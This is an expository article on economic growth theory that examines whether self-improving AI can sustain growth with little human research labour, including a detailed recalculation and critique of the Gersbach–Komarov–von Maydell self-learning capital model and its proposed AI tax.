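# Can AI sustain long-run growth when little labour is used in its development? Self-improving technology in growth models

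## How growth models treat research and labour

Growth theory tries to explain why output per person rises over decades and centuries. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, puts the American growth rate at around 2 per cent a year for the past 150 years. Growth models are small systems of equations in which people and machines produce goods, and some of the people produce better technology. Over the past decade, some economists have added artificial intelligence to these models, either as a substitute for human researchers or as a technology that improves through its own use. Their work raises the question of whether technology can keep advancing when few or no people work on it, which hardly came up while all researchers were human. The answer depends largely on how a model describes the production of new ideas.

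### Why ideas drive growth

In most production, workers and machines are poor substitutes for each other, so a firm that keeps adding machines to the same workforce gains less from each additional one. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) draw the usual conclusion that, as long as workers and machines remain poor substitutes, sustained growth requires technology that makes each worker more productive.

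Technology can do this because many people can use the same idea at once. A computer is a rival good because only one worker can use it at a time, so equipping a million workers takes a million computers. The code of a spreadsheet program is nonrival because a million people can run it once somebody has written it. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas rather than on ideas per person, which is why Jones links living standards to the number of people who look for ideas.

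The modern form of the argument comes from Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990). Romer imagines a firm that designs and manufactures a disk drive. The firm can double its output by adding a second factory and a second set of workers, because reusing the design costs nothing. If it also doubles its engineering hours, and this raises the drive's capacity by half, the total storage it produces triples. Output more than doubles when every input doubles, which economists call increasing returns. Human skill can't be copied for free as a design can. Teaching a second person to add costs as much as teaching the first, and the skill is lost when its owner dies, whereas a design outlives its designer and anyone with the file can copy it. Because lives are finite, each person can acquire only so much skill, while the stock of designs can grow without limit.

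### The idea production function

Someone still has to come up with the designs. Most growth models describe that work with a single equation, the idea production function:

new ideas = c × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, c is a constant, and R is the research input, which in the older models simply means the number of researchers. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, g:

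g = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures the returns to parallel research, which is the percentage rise in the flow of new ideas when research input rises by 1 per cent at a given moment. If separate teams often make the same discovery, λ is below one. The exponent β measures diminishing returns to ideas, or how much harder further improvement becomes as technology advances. A 2 per cent improvement takes the same effort at any level of technology when β = 0, but twice the effort once technology has doubled when β = 1 and λ = 1.

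Romer's equation is the case β = 0 and λ = 1, so growth is proportional to the human capital in research, and a fixed research staff can keep technology growing at a fixed rate for ever. Romer acknowledged that "unbounded growth is more like an assumption than a result of the model". He defended the assumption on the grounds that recent history gave no sign of research opportunities running out, and that the very distant future mattered little for the questions he wanted to answer.

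If growth is proportional to the number of researchers, though, doubling their number should double the growth rate. *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995) argued that the record of industrialised countries contradicts this, and proposed a modified model that amounts to setting β above 0. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) later supported this argument, calculating that the regular doubling of computer chip density had come to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

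Rising research effort and flat growth could also mean that extra researchers hardly help, in which case λ and β could both be close to zero. Trammell and Korinek point out that the estimates of Bloom and colleagues give only the ratio of the two parameters, so both could be very low or very high. The difference matters for AI because an enormous number of automated researchers would speed up growth very little if λ is near zero, but a constant number could sustain growth if β is near zero. Other economists have defended β = 0 by assuming that it holds within each product line, while new product lines absorb the extra researchers. Jones thinks the evidence counts against this, because β is also above 0 for individual products and firms.

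### Growth when the research workforce grows

With β above 0, steady growth takes an ever larger research effort. The equation also shows how fast that effort has to expand. Suppose research labour grows at rate n, and look for a balanced growth path: a long-run path on which every quantity grows at a constant rate, though the rates may differ. On such a path g does not change, so the product R^λ × A^(−β) cannot change either. The first factor grows at λn and the second shrinks at βg. They have to cancel:

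λn − βg = 0, and so g = λn/β

The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research, or r. In the long run, 1 per cent more research input yields r per cent more technology. Jones estimates from data for the whole US economy that β is about 3. If β = 3.1, λ = 1 and n = 1 per cent, then r is about 0.32 and technology grows by about 0.32 per cent a year, doubling in about 215 years.

Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. It comes from research inside the model, but it lasts only while research input keeps growing. With human researchers, that ultimately requires a growing population. Other changes affect the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. In the example, doubling the share of people who do research eventually raises technology by about 25 per cent, but growth then returns to 0.32 per cent.

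Actual American growth has been several times faster than that. Jones attributes more than 80 per cent of growth since 1950 to gains that cannot continue indefinitely: longer schooling, a rising share of people in research, and a better allocation of talent and other resources. The effect of such gains on growth can take a very long time to fade. If growth starts at 2 per cent and the long-run rate is 1 per cent, half the gap closes in 14 years when β is 3, but in about 200 years when β is 0.2. A boost from AI could therefore last for generations even if it does not change the model's long-run growth rate.

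An economy may not approach its balanced growth path smoothly, or reach it at all. In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which old knowledge also becomes obsolete. If accumulated knowledge makes new discoveries hard enough, the economy can alternate between periods of high and low innovation.

### What a constant research workforce yields

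Setting n = 0 in the formula gives a long-run growth rate of zero for any β above 0. That is not the same as an end to progress. With R constant, the idea production function has the solution

A(t) = A(0) × (1 + βg₀t)^(1/β)

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start and t is time in years. The growth rate itself follows g₀/(1 + βg₀t). Groth, Koch and Steger (2010), in *When economic growth is less than exponential*, use this family of paths to fill the gap between exponential growth and stagnation. As β approaches 0 the formula turns into ordinary exponential growth. For β above 0, technology rises as a power of time: its growth rate sinks towards zero, but its level eventually passes any number one cares to name. For β below 0 the bracket shrinks to nothing at a finite date, and technology goes to infinity. The table starts each case at 2 per cent growth and keeps the number of researchers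 constant.

| β | Growth rate after 50 years | Technology after 50 years (start = 1) | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 4.0% | 4.0 | Infinite in year 100 |
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.7 | Grows at 2% for ever |
| 0.2 | 1.7% | 2.5 | Growth fades slowly |
| 3.1 | 0.5% | 1.6 | Growth fades quickly |

Groth and colleagues object to the economist Alwyn Young's remark that development "grinds to a halt" in a model of this kind. Their objection is mathematically correct, but it makes little difference to people living in such an economy if β is large. When β is 3.1, technology takes about 120 years to double the first time and more than a thousand years to double again.

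The slow climb also requires that people stay in research. If the planner in Groth and colleagues' model values future consumption less than present consumption, the planner eventually moves all labour into manufacturing and growth stops. Jones shows a similar effect when the number of researchers falls at a constant rate. Technology then approaches a finite ceiling, even at β = 0. With λ = 1, initial growth of 2 per cent and a research workforce that shrinks by 1 per cent a year, the ceiling is 7.4 times the starting level at β = 0 and 1.9 times at β = 3.1.

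When β is below 0, growth is explosive. The growth rate keeps rising and the equations reach infinity at a finite date, which no real economy can do. Groth and colleagues would use such a path only to describe a passing phase, and Jones notes that if there is a best possible idea, technology would reach it at a finite date and could go no further. An explosive result is therefore best read as a forecast that growth will accelerate until something outside the equation limits it.

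A constant workforce produces constant growth only if β is exactly 0. This is a knife-edge condition, because even the smallest departure eventually makes growth fade or explode. Critics of Romer's model emphasise this, and they are right over an infinite horizon, but the matter is less clear over a century or two. With β = 0.01 and initial growth of 2 per cent, the growth rate takes 5,000 years to halve. Growth can slow much sooner in fast-moving technologies. With Jones's figures for chip density, 35 per cent annual growth and β = 0.2, the growth rate would halve in about 14 years if the research staff stayed constant.

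In a 1988 model, Robert Lucas let human capital grow in proportion to itself, so the quality of a constant workforce could rise exponentially. Better researchers could then take the place of more researchers. This is another knife-edge assumption. Jones objects that it requires a student whose parents have twice the human capital to learn twice as much per hour, and he sees essentially no evidence for that. The objection doesn't apply to population growth, because people do reproduce in proportion to their number.

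Without more researchers, the growth rate may hold steady, fade while technology keeps improving, or rise until the equations break down. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply the same division to AI that helps to improve AI. They hold outside inputs such as human labour and the computing power for training fixed, then ask how much a 1 per cent advance in technology changes the flow of further advances. Progress fizzles out if the flow rises by less than 1 per cent, and the acceleration sustains itself if it rises by more.

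### Three meanings of "little labour"

"Little labour", like "growth persists", is ambiguous. It may mean that nobody works in the AI sector, although people elsewhere may do research that AI depends on, or that the number of people in that sector is constant. It may also mean that people do a small share of the research tasks and AI does the rest, however many people are needed for that share.

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. In Romer's model, a constant research staff produces constant growth, but with no researchers (R = 0) there are no new ideas. Growth in Jones's version also stops without researchers, and a constant number of them produces only fading growth. In the 2022 model by Gersbach, Komarov and von Maydell, AI improves as researchers in another sector apply it, so growth can continue with no one working in the AI sector as long as those researchers remain.

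The share of tasks is the most misleading of the three measures. Jones works through a case with λ = 1 in which machines perform a fraction f of research tasks and the supply of machines grows with the economy's output. As long as f is below β, technology grows in the long run at n/(β − f). With β = 3.1 and n = 1 per cent, automating 90 per cent of research raises growth from 0.32 to about 0.45 per cent a year. Although people then do only a tenth of the tasks, long-run growth is still proportional to human population growth, and it still fades if the population stops growing.

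Employment figures can also overstate how much progress depends on human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish AI's ability to do research from its actual use in place of people, because regulation or slow adoption could keep researchers employed after AI could match their work at the same cost.

In these models, growing numbers of researchers offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas. If people no longer do this, growth can continue only if another input does it or ideas stop getting harder to find. Computers are one possibility, because an economy can accumulate them by investing part of its output, which it cannot do with human labour in these models. Other possibilities are discoveries in neighbouring fields and the improving quality of AI itself.

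## AI that improves by being applied in other research

Most machines wear out with use, but *Evolving the Productivity Equation* (2025), a paper on whether AI counts as a new factor of production, argues that AI can get better. A coding assistant, for instance, might learn from the code it helps write and from its users' feedback. An economy could then get better AI by using it, even if no one worked on developing it.

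Gersbach, Komarov and von Maydell (2022) built a growth model on this idea in *Artificial Intelligence as Self-Learning Capital*. They use "self-learning capital" to mean AI whose quality rises through its application as well as through developers' work. They conclude that AI can keep improving in the long run with few or no people working on it. Von Maydell (2024) later included the discussion paper in a doctoral dissertation at ETH Zurich.

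### Three sectors and three groups of people

The model has three sectors. Applied research produces blueprints, which are designs for products. The AI sector consists of a few large software firms, each selling its own variant of AI. Final-good firms combine workers, physical capital, AI and blueprints to make a single consumption good.

The population is constant and has three groups. Low-skilled people can work only in final production. High-skilled people and entrepreneurs can work in any sector and are equally productive in any given job. Entrepreneurs also own the AI firms and receive the profits.

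Output in each period is

Y = B × (l + φA·A + φR·R)^(1−α) × K^α

Here l is the number of workers in final production, K is physical capital, B is a constant and α is the share of capital in production. A now stands for the level of AI alone and R for the stock of blueprints, whereas in the idea production function they stood for technology in general and research input. One unit of AI can replace φA workers, and one unit of blueprints can replace φR workers. The three terms in the bracket add up to the effective input into production. Because they are added, workers, AI and blueprints are perfect substitutes, so plenty of one can make up for a shortage of another.

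### How AI and blueprints improve

Two equations govern progress:

A(t) = R(t−1)^q × (1 + θA·lA)

R(t) = R(t−1) × (1 + θR·lR + ψA·lA)

Periods are numbered t. The share of the population that works in AI is lA, and the share in applied research is lR. The AI equation describes a single firm, which employs lA/N of the population when N firms divide the developers equally. Gersbach and colleagues illustrate the model with the following values.

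| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| q | Percentage gain in AI from 1 per cent more blueprints | 0.2 |
| θA | Productivity of AI developers | 6 |
| θR | Productivity of applied researchers | 3 |
| ψA | Contribution of AI developers to applied research | 0.3 |
| φA | Workers that one unit of AI replaces | 9 |
| φR | Workers that one unit of blueprints replaces | 1.5 |
| N | Number of AI firms | 5 |
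| lH + lE | High-skilled people plus entrepreneurs | 0.3 + 0.1 |

In the blueprint equation, each researcher increases the existing stock of blueprints by a fixed percentage. Researchers can build on all earlier blueprints because a firm keeps exclusive rights to its own for only one period. AI developers also contribute a little, because the two groups exchange knowledge. This unpaid effect of work in one field on progress in another is the spillover ψA.

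In the AI equation, blueprints stand for opportunities to apply AI. A larger stock gives AI more applications to learn from, but each additional one improves it less than the one before, so Gersbach and colleagues set q between 0 and 1. At q = 0.2, doubling the number of blueprints raises the level of AI by 15 per cent, and doubling that level takes 32 times as many blueprints.

They take the idea of diminishing returns from Kenneth Arrow's 1962 work on learning by doing. Arrow described a Swedish ironworks where output per hour of work rose by nearly 2 per cent a year for 15 years without new investment. But such gains tend to peter out within a single production line.

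Neither equation includes the previous period's level of AI. If the AI firms were given algorithms twice as good as their own, output would rise for one period, but in the next period AI would return to the level that blueprints and developers determine. Developers have a lasting effect only through their spillover to blueprints. Their direct contribution multiplies the current level of AI by 1 + θA·lA, and this gain disappears in the period they leave. In the example, the last group to leave is a tenth of the population, spread over five firms, and its departure makes AI about 11 per cent worse than it would otherwise have been.

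In the model by Gersbach and colleagues, AI is also missing from the blueprint equation, so better AI doesn't make applied researchers any faster. The AI learns from the growth of research that people carry out, so the term "self-learning" overstates its independence. In *Evolving the Productivity Equation*, by contrast, use and quality reinforce each other, which could produce increasing returns in some settings.

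### Growth with nobody in the AI sector

High-skilled people and entrepreneurs move between sectors several times before the economy settles, with all of them eventually working in applied research. An additional AI developer raises effective input in proportion to R^q, while an additional researcher raises it in proportion to R. Since q is below 1, research eventually pays better, even for entrepreneurs who would earn larger AI profits if they stayed.

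With nobody in AI, lA = 0 and lR equals the skilled share of the population, lH + lE. The blueprint equation becomes

R(t) = R(t−1) × (1 + θR·(lH + lE))

so blueprints grow at the constant rate gR = θR·(lH + lE). The AI equation shrinks to A(t) = R(t−1)^q. Dividing next period's AI by this period's gives

A(t+1)/A(t) = (R(t)/R(t−1))^q = (1 + gR)^q

and AI therefore grows at gA = (1 + gR)^q − 1. Diminishing returns to application slow AI down without stopping it, because the stock of blueprints grows exponentially and a fixed power of an exponential is still an exponential.

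With θR = 3 and a skilled share of 0.4, blueprints grow by 120 per cent per period. AI grows by 2.2^0.2 − 1, or about 17 per cent. The AI firms no longer have any staff, but the product they sell keeps improving, and their profits also grow by 17 per cent per period.

These numbers are only illustrative. The example's other settings, such as capital depreciation of 5 per cent per period, suggest that a period is a year, and no economy more than doubles its stock of designs every year. The values of θA and θR also violate the model's assumptions that both lie between 0 and 1 and that θR is larger than θA.

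A more realistic version would set θR to 0.05, so that blueprints grow by 2 per cent a year. AI would then improve by only 0.4 per cent a year and take about 175 years to double. The result is sensitive to q, and Gersbach and colleagues offer no evidence for its value. If q were 0.8, AI would improve by 1.6 per cent a year.

The model uses "little labour" only in the sense that nobody works in the AI sector. In the example, 40 per cent of the population does applied research. If all these people moved to final production, the stock of blueprints would stop growing at once, and AI would stop improving one period later.

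### Why AI stops mattering for growth

AI grows more slowly than blueprints, so its share of effective input shrinks towards zero. In the example, AI supplies about half of effective input when the last developers leave, a quarter two periods later and 0.2 per cent after ten periods. By then AI is nearly five times better, but the stock of blueprints is more than 2,600 times larger.

Effective input therefore eventually grows at the same rate as blueprints. Capital must grow as fast as output for its rate of return to stay constant, so output and capital also grow at gR. To prove that the economy converges to this path, Gersbach and colleagues divide the equations by R and drop the terms for AI and labour, because both become negligible.

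The formula gR = θR·(lH + lE) contains none of the parameters that describe AI, so an economy with the same researchers but no AI would grow just as fast in the long run. Its effective input would be lower at first, but the percentage gap would shrink to zero.

Developers leave the AI sector in this model because blueprints have become so plentiful that an hour of research adds more to output than an hour spent on AI. AI does not take over their jobs, since it never develops AI in the model. Pay in AI relative to pay in research falls in proportion to R^(q−1), and the contribution of AI relative to that of blueprints falls at the same rate for the same reason.

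Perfect substitution also matters for this result. Blueprints can make up for slow progress in AI because final-good firms can use them instead. If production needed both, the slower-growing one would limit output growth.

### The spillover from AI developers

The spillover ψA reaches applied research only through people who work in AI. When they leave, ψA·lA falls to zero however large ψA is, so the spillover has no effect on the long-run growth rate. A spillover from the stock of AI, rather than from its developers, would not vanish.

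In the model, though, the economy needs a positive ψA to reach its steady state. Skilled people enter AI first, because applied research doesn't pay well enough while blueprints are scarce. Until someone enters applied research, the spillover is the only source of new blueprints. In the example, it raises the stock by 12 per cent per period once all skilled people work in AI. If ψA were zero, the stock would never grow and applied research would never become attractive.

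Gersbach and colleagues call the complete absence of AI workers "quite stark" and attribute it to assumptions they made to keep the mathematics manageable. They suggest that AI might need some minimum of human labour to keep improving, but they do not work this case out. The equations imply that if 5 per cent of the population has to stay in AI, blueprint growth in the example falls from 120 to 106.5 per cent per period, because θR is larger than ψA and each developer would have contributed more as a researcher.

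AI growth falls too, from about 17.1 to 15.6 per cent. The developers make AI 6 per cent better at first, but by the fifth period it is worse than it would have been without them. So a fixed minimum of AI labour would leave growth constant but somewhat lower. The finding that AI can keep improving with few developers still holds when their number is above zero.

### When AI learns without diminishing returns

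In an appendix, Gersbach and colleagues look at the case q = 1, in which 1 per cent more blueprints always improves AI by 1 per cent. As the stock of blueprints grows, pay then rises at the same rate in AI and applied research, so pay in research no longer overtakes pay in AI. Skilled people who leave final production stay in the first sector they join. The other parameters determine which of three steady states the economy reaches, and AI and blueprints grow at the same rate in all three. The last column uses the example's values for θR, ψA and the two skilled groups.

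| Where skilled people work | Growth rate of blueprints and AI | Rate per period |
|---|---|---|
| All in applied research | θR·(lH + lE) | 120% |
| High-skilled in research, entrepreneurs in AI | θR·lH + ψA·lE | 93% |
| All in AI | ψA·(lH + lE) | 12% |

The appendix prints φA in the first two formulas, but the blueprint equation implies that it should be θR. Here the spillover does affect long-run growth whenever some people remain in AI, and it is the only source of growth when everyone does.

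If q rises to 1, so that AI learns better from its applications, and the example's other parameters stay the same, the economy belongs in the bottom row. High-skilled people earn about 7 per cent more in AI than in research at any stock of blueprints, and the advantage is larger for entrepreneurs. Provided that the economy starts with enough blueprints to grow at all, everyone with the necessary skills ends up in AI. Growth is then 12 per cent per period instead of 120, because people have left the research that supplies AI's applications. Wages do not prevent this, since they reflect what a blueprint adds to output today but not its value to later researchers.

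The top row is the strongest version of the paper's claim. The economy would reach this case if, for example, θA were 2 instead of 6. AI would improve as fast as blueprints with nobody employed to develop it, and it would permanently supply about 73 per cent of effective input. But this result requires q to be exactly 1. If q is even slightly lower, AI's share eventually shrinks to nothing. If q is slightly higher, work on AI eventually pays more than research, and skilled people move back to it.

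AI could also stay important if something else kept raising its value. Gersbach and colleagues sketch an extension in which publicly funded basic research increases φA, the number of workers that a unit of AI can replace. Each person doing this research raises φA by a fixed percentage per period. They discuss how this would change the timing of workers' moves but do not solve for the long run.

AI keeps its importance if its contribution to effective input, φA·A, grows faster than that of blueprints, which requires φA to rise by more than (1 + gR)^(1−q) − 1 per period. With blueprint growth of 2 per cent and q = 0.2, this threshold is about 1.6 per cent a year. Relative pay depends on the same comparison, so skilled people would return to the AI sector once φA grew faster than this. Basic research can therefore make AI important in the long run, but people then work on AI again, both in basic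 research and in the AI firms.

### What happens if blueprints get harder to find

All these growth rates depend on the blueprint equation, in which a fixed number of researchers raises the stock of blueprints at a constant percentage rate for ever. This is Romer's assumption of β = 0 and λ = 1, applied to blueprints. It implies that raising the skilled share of the population from 40 to 50 per cent would permanently raise the growth rate by a quarter.

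Research effort has risen without faster growth. Jones (1995) used this as evidence against Romer's model, and it counts against this prediction too. The evidence covers whole economies, so applied research might be an exception, but Gersbach and colleagues give no reason to think so.

The assumption is easy to relax. Let the growth that each researcher produces fall as blueprints accumulate:

R(t) = R(t−1) × (1 + θR·lR·R(t−1)^(−β))

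The AI equation is unchanged, with nobody working on AI and q = 0.2. In the table, the number of blueprints initially grows by 2 per cent a year, and the number of researchers stays constant.

| β | Blueprint growth after 50 years | AI growth after 50 years | AI after 50 years (start = 1) | Years for AI to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 0.40% | 1.22 | 175 |
| 0.2 | 1.7% | 0.33% | 1.20 | 250 |
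| 3.1 | 0.5% | 0.10% | 1.10 | about 750,000 |

For any β above 0, the growth of both stocks falls towards zero. Diminishing returns now slow AI in two ways, because blueprints arrive more slowly and each one improves AI by less. At β = 3.1, which is close to Jones's estimate for the whole US economy, AI never stops improving, but it improves too slowly for anyone to notice. At β = 0.2, the first 50 years look almost the same as in the original model. The linear equation may therefore be a reasonable approximation over a few decades if applied research has a low β, but it cannot support a claim about permanent growth.

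In the table, all skilled people work in applied research and none in AI, but diminishing returns can change this result. With the new equation, an additional researcher adds blueprints in proportion to R^(1−β), while an additional developer still improves AI in proportion to R^q. As blueprints accumulate, research keeps its advantage only if 1 − β is larger than q, so at q = 0.2, β must be below 0.8. Above that value, work on AI eventually pays better, and skilled people return to the AI sector even as growth fades.

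## When workers enter and leave AI development, and what taxes change

In the model by Gersbach and colleagues, skilled people move into AI development and then out again before the economy reaches its steady state. Taxes and subsidies can change when they move, and therefore how good AI is at a given date. These policies cannot change the long-run growth rate unless the economy has too few blueprints to start growing at all.

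### The minimum stock of blueprints

At the start, everyone works in final production. The AI firms already exist, but nobody develops AI or makes blueprints, so neither improves.

An entrepreneur who leaves final production to develop AI gives up the ordinary wage, w. In return, one firm's AI improves by θA·R^q, where R is the previous period's stock of blueprints. Each unit of AI replaces φA workers, but only one of the N competing variants gets better. The move therefore pays if

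θA·φA·R^q / N > 1, and so R > (N/(θA·φA))^(1/q)

With the example's values, this minimum is 0.0000068, at which blueprints do the work of about one person in 100,000. The example starts with a stock of 0.05, more than 7,000 times the minimum, so growth is certain. But the minimum is very sensitive to the parameters. Since 1/q is 5, halving φA makes the minimum 32 times as large.

An economy below the minimum cannot reach it through growth, because nobody makes the missing blueprints, so AI stays at its initial level forever.

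### Four moves between sectors

People change sectors when the stock of blueprints reaches certain levels, which Gersbach and colleagues call "tipping points". There are four, and each depends on a comparison of pay.

AI firms pay their developers less than the developers add to output. Customers cannot perfectly replace one firm's variant of AI with another's, so each firm can keep its price above its costs. In the example, the elasticity of substitution between variants, σ, is 1.8, so developers receive (σ−1)/σ, or 44 per cent, of what they add. The other 56 per cent goes to the entrepreneurs as profit.

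In the example, the possible earnings are the following multiples of the wage in final production:

- AI wage: 4.8 × R^0.2
- AI wage plus the extra profit: 10.8 × R^0.2
- Applied research wage: 4.5 × R

The table shows when each group moves. The last column recalculates the dates from the published equations and parameters.

| Move | Condition | Blueprints needed | Published period | Recalculated period |
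|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrepreneurs enter AI | 10.8 × R^0.2 > 1 | 0.0000068 | 2 | 2 |
| High-skilled people enter AI | 4.8 × R^0.2 > 1 | 0.00039 | 4 | 2 |
| High-skilled people leave for research | 4.5 × R > 4.8 × R^0.2 | 1.08 | 33 | 30 |
| Entrepreneurs leave for research | 4.5 × R > 10.8 × R^0.2 | 2.99 | 37 | 32 |

Entrepreneurs need fewer blueprints than high-skilled people to enter AI development because they earn profits as well as wages. The developers' spillover then increases the stock of blueprints until research pays more than the AI wage, and high-skilled people leave AI. Entrepreneurs stay until research pays enough to replace both the wage and the profit they gain from working in AI, and they keep their firms when they leave.

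The two groups differ only if entrepreneurs decide collectively. Each AI firm has infinitely many owners, so a single entrepreneur who stayed in final production would keep practically the same profits while the others did the work. Entrepreneurs who reasoned this way would compare only wages, as high-skilled people do. Both groups would then move at the same time, and growth would need a starting stock of 0.00039.

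The order in which high-skilled people change sectors also depends on the example's values for θA and θR, which lie outside the model's limits. If those two values were within the limits and the others were unchanged, AI development would never pay the highest of the three wages, so high-skilled people would move directly from final production to research.

### Why the published dates do not fit

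The starting stock of 0.05 is already 127 times the stock needed for high-skilled people to enter AI. At that stock, the AI wage is 2.6 times the wage in final production, so they should enter with the entrepreneurs in period 2. Nothing in the published equations delays their entry until period 4.

The later dates don't fit either. With everyone in AI from period 2, blueprints grow by 12 per cent per period, and high-skilled people leave in period 30, when the stock has reached the necessary level. If high-skilled people entered in period 4, they would leave in period 31 and the entrepreneurs in period 33, still earlier than published. The published gap of four periods between the two departures is also too long, because blueprints grow by 93 per cent per period once high-skilled people do research, and the stock reaches 2.99 in only two periods.

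These errors do not change the sequence of moves, but they mean the example cannot show how long an economy would spend developing AI. Its growth rates are also too high for that.

### What a planner would do differently

Gersbach and colleagues compare the market with a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who assigns people to sectors to maximize lifetime well-being. They find five effects that make the market's outcome differ from the planner's.

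| Effect | Cause | Consequence in the market |
|---|---|---|
| Wage effect | AI firms pay developers less than they add to output | High-skilled people enter AI too late and leave too early |
| Profit effect | Entrepreneurs receive the part that developers do not | Cancels the wage effect for entrepreneurs |
| Knowledge spillovers | Nobody pays developers for their contribution to blueprints | People enter AI too late and leave too early |
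| Application gains | Nobody pays researchers for making later AI better | People leave AI too late |
| Inter-temporal spillovers | Nobody pays researchers for helping later researchers | People leave AI too late |

The planner would start AI development with fewer blueprints than the market needs. By Gersbach and colleagues' formula, the planner's minimum in the example is 0.0000040. An economy with a starting stock between this value and the market's minimum of 0.0000068 would grow under the planner but stagnate in the market. Above that range, the planner and the market both end up with all skilled people in applied research and the same long-run growth rate.

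Some of the effects delay people's departure from AI and others hasten it, so theory alone cannot show whether they stay too long. In the numerical example they do. The planner puts all skilled people into AI in period 1 and moves them all to research in period 28. Compared with the recalculated market dates, this makes the stock of blueprints about five times as large in the long run, and AI about 38 per cent better. The gap never closes, although both economies grow at the same rate.

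Period 28, however, is far too late. If the planner instead sent all skilled people to applied research in period 1, output with the same amount of capital would be 21 per cent lower in period 1, 13 per cent lower in period 2 and 2 per cent lower in period 3. From period 4 it would be higher, and by period 10 almost nine times as high, because blueprints would grow by 120 per cent per period instead of 12. The planner could cover the early shortfall by drawing on the economy's large capital stock and replace that capital by period 5. Nobody would have to consume less in any period, so every planner who values consumption would prefer this plan.

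Gersbach and colleagues miss it because of how they value future blueprints. Their condition sets the value of a blueprint equal to the cost of making it with people taken from final production. This is correct if skilled people work in both final production and research, but in the example they all work in AI, so the condition leaves out most of the value that a larger stock of blueprints has for later researchers.

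Elsewhere, the paper does allow for a planner who sends skilled people directly to research and never employs anyone in AI. With the example's parameters, that would be better than the plan the paper presents as optimal.

### The subsidy, the profit tax and the AI tax

Gersbach and colleagues propose three measures to reproduce the planner's dates in a market, with a lump-sum tax on everyone to cover any net cost.

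The government would begin by subsidising the price of AI, which allows AI firms to pay higher wages. The subsidy has to offset both the low wages and the unpaid spillover to research:

subsidy = 1 − ((σ−1)/σ) × ((θR − ψA)/θR)

With the published parameters, the subsidy is 1 − 0.44 × 0.9, or 60 per cent. The published figure is 92 per cent, which results from also dividing the product by the number of AI firms, five. But the number of firms affects the market and the planner equally, so it cancels out of the formula. A 92 per cent subsidy would draw people into AI at a stock about 3,000 times smaller than the planner's minimum. In the example, neither rate would change anyone's decision to enter, because AI already pays much better than final production at the starting stock.

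The profit tax is 100 per cent. Without it, entrepreneurs would respond to both the subsidised wage and the profit, and enter AI earlier than the planner wants. The tax also makes them leave at the same time as high-skilled people. The tax does no harm in the model because the number of AI firms is fixed, but in practice few people would found a company if the government took all its profits.

Once all skilled people work in AI, the government replaces the subsidy with a tax on the price of AI. The published rate of 9.87 per cent follows from the parameters. When the planner moves people in period 28, the stock of blueprints is 0.952 and AI still pays 11 per cent more than research. The tax removes this difference by lowering pay in AI. It doesn't change the price buyers pay, which depends on how many workers AI can replace.

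With the tax, high-skilled people leave AI development only two periods earlier, in period 28 instead of 30. The tax needs to change their choice in only one period, because the stock of blueprints then more than doubles and research pays better even without the tax. A tax of 9.87 per cent produces the published plan, but it is not optimal, because period 28 is not the best time for them to leave.

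### What the case for an AI tax rests on

The argument for this tax is that the market underpays applied researchers, because their pay leaves out how much a blueprint helps later researchers and improves later AI. Skilled people therefore stay in AI when they would contribute more in applied research.

A subsidy that raised research pay by 11 per cent would have the same effect in period 28 as the AI tax. It would also address the underpayment of research directly, but Gersbach and colleagues do not include it among their measures. The choice between subsidy and tax matters at the start of the example, when research pays less than a quarter of the wage in final production. A high enough AI tax would then drive high-skilled people back to final production, where they would create no blueprints. To attract them to research from untaxed AI, a subsidy would have to raise research pay almost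 twelvefold.

The argument also assumes that blueprints never get harder to find. If they do, each blueprint contributes less to later research as the stock grows, and there is less reason to move people out of AI early.

Most other arguments for taxing AI start from displaced workers or lost revenue. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) worry that machines able to do virtually all economically valuable work could gradually erode revenue from taxes on labour income and human consumption. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that taxing AI is optimal once people in cognitive jobs begin to consider manual work. The survey *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an argument by Falk and Tsoukalas that is closer in form to the one by Gersbach and colleagues, because it also concerns a cost that firms ignore. When firms replace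 workers with AI, the workers spend less, and other firms lose customers.

None of these arguments requires skilled people to be more useful in applied research than in AI. Gersbach and colleagues' tax could be justified even if AI displaced nobody, and it would do little for people who lose from AI. In a 2023 seminar abstract, Gersbach and colleagues noted that incomes diverge as AI rises. This happens in their model because, in the steady state, the wage in final production is constant while the wage in research grows as fast as the number of blueprints. Low-skilled people share in growth only through their savings and through the profits of research firms, which are distributed equally in the model.

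Their wage can even fall along the way, because it depends on capital per unit of effective input. If AI and blueprints double effective input before capital has time to grow, the wage drops by about 19 per cent. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) reaches a similar result with a model in which people also produce AI. During the transition, workers whom AI can replace earn less even though total output rises. Those who can build AI do better, because other sectors have to compete with AI firms for them. Redistributing the extra output could leave everyone better off.

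### How patents and basic research shift the dates

Gersbach and colleagues sketch two extensions that would keep people in AI longer. In one, research firms patent a share of their blueprints, and competitors cannot build on those blueprints. With ten equal firms and half of all blueprints patented, each firm could use 55 per cent of the total stock. Research pay would fall in proportion, and high-skilled people would leave AI when the stock reached about 2.3 instead of 1.08.

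The direction of this effect is plausible, but the published equation is not suitable for calculating dates. It adds the competitors' blueprints a firm can access to the firm's own stock, so blueprints multiply even if nobody does research. It also leaves out the usual argument for patents, that longer protection makes a blueprint more valuable to its owner and so could raise research pay.

The other extension is publicly funded basic research that raises φA. Doubling φA at the start would cut the stocks needed for entry into AI to one thirty-second of their original level, which could start growth in an economy stuck below the minimum. It would also raise the stocks at which people leave AI by a factor of 2.4, so high-skilled people in the example would stay until period 37 instead of period 30. This calculation ignores the people who do the basic research. The government has to pay them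 enough to leave their other jobs, and AI or applied research loses their work in the meantime.

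## AI that carries out its own development

In the model by Gersbach and colleagues, AI improves only because people elsewhere keep producing blueprints. In the purest form of self-improving technology, AI does all the research. Growth then depends on whether AI increases its own research capacity faster than further improvements become harder to make.

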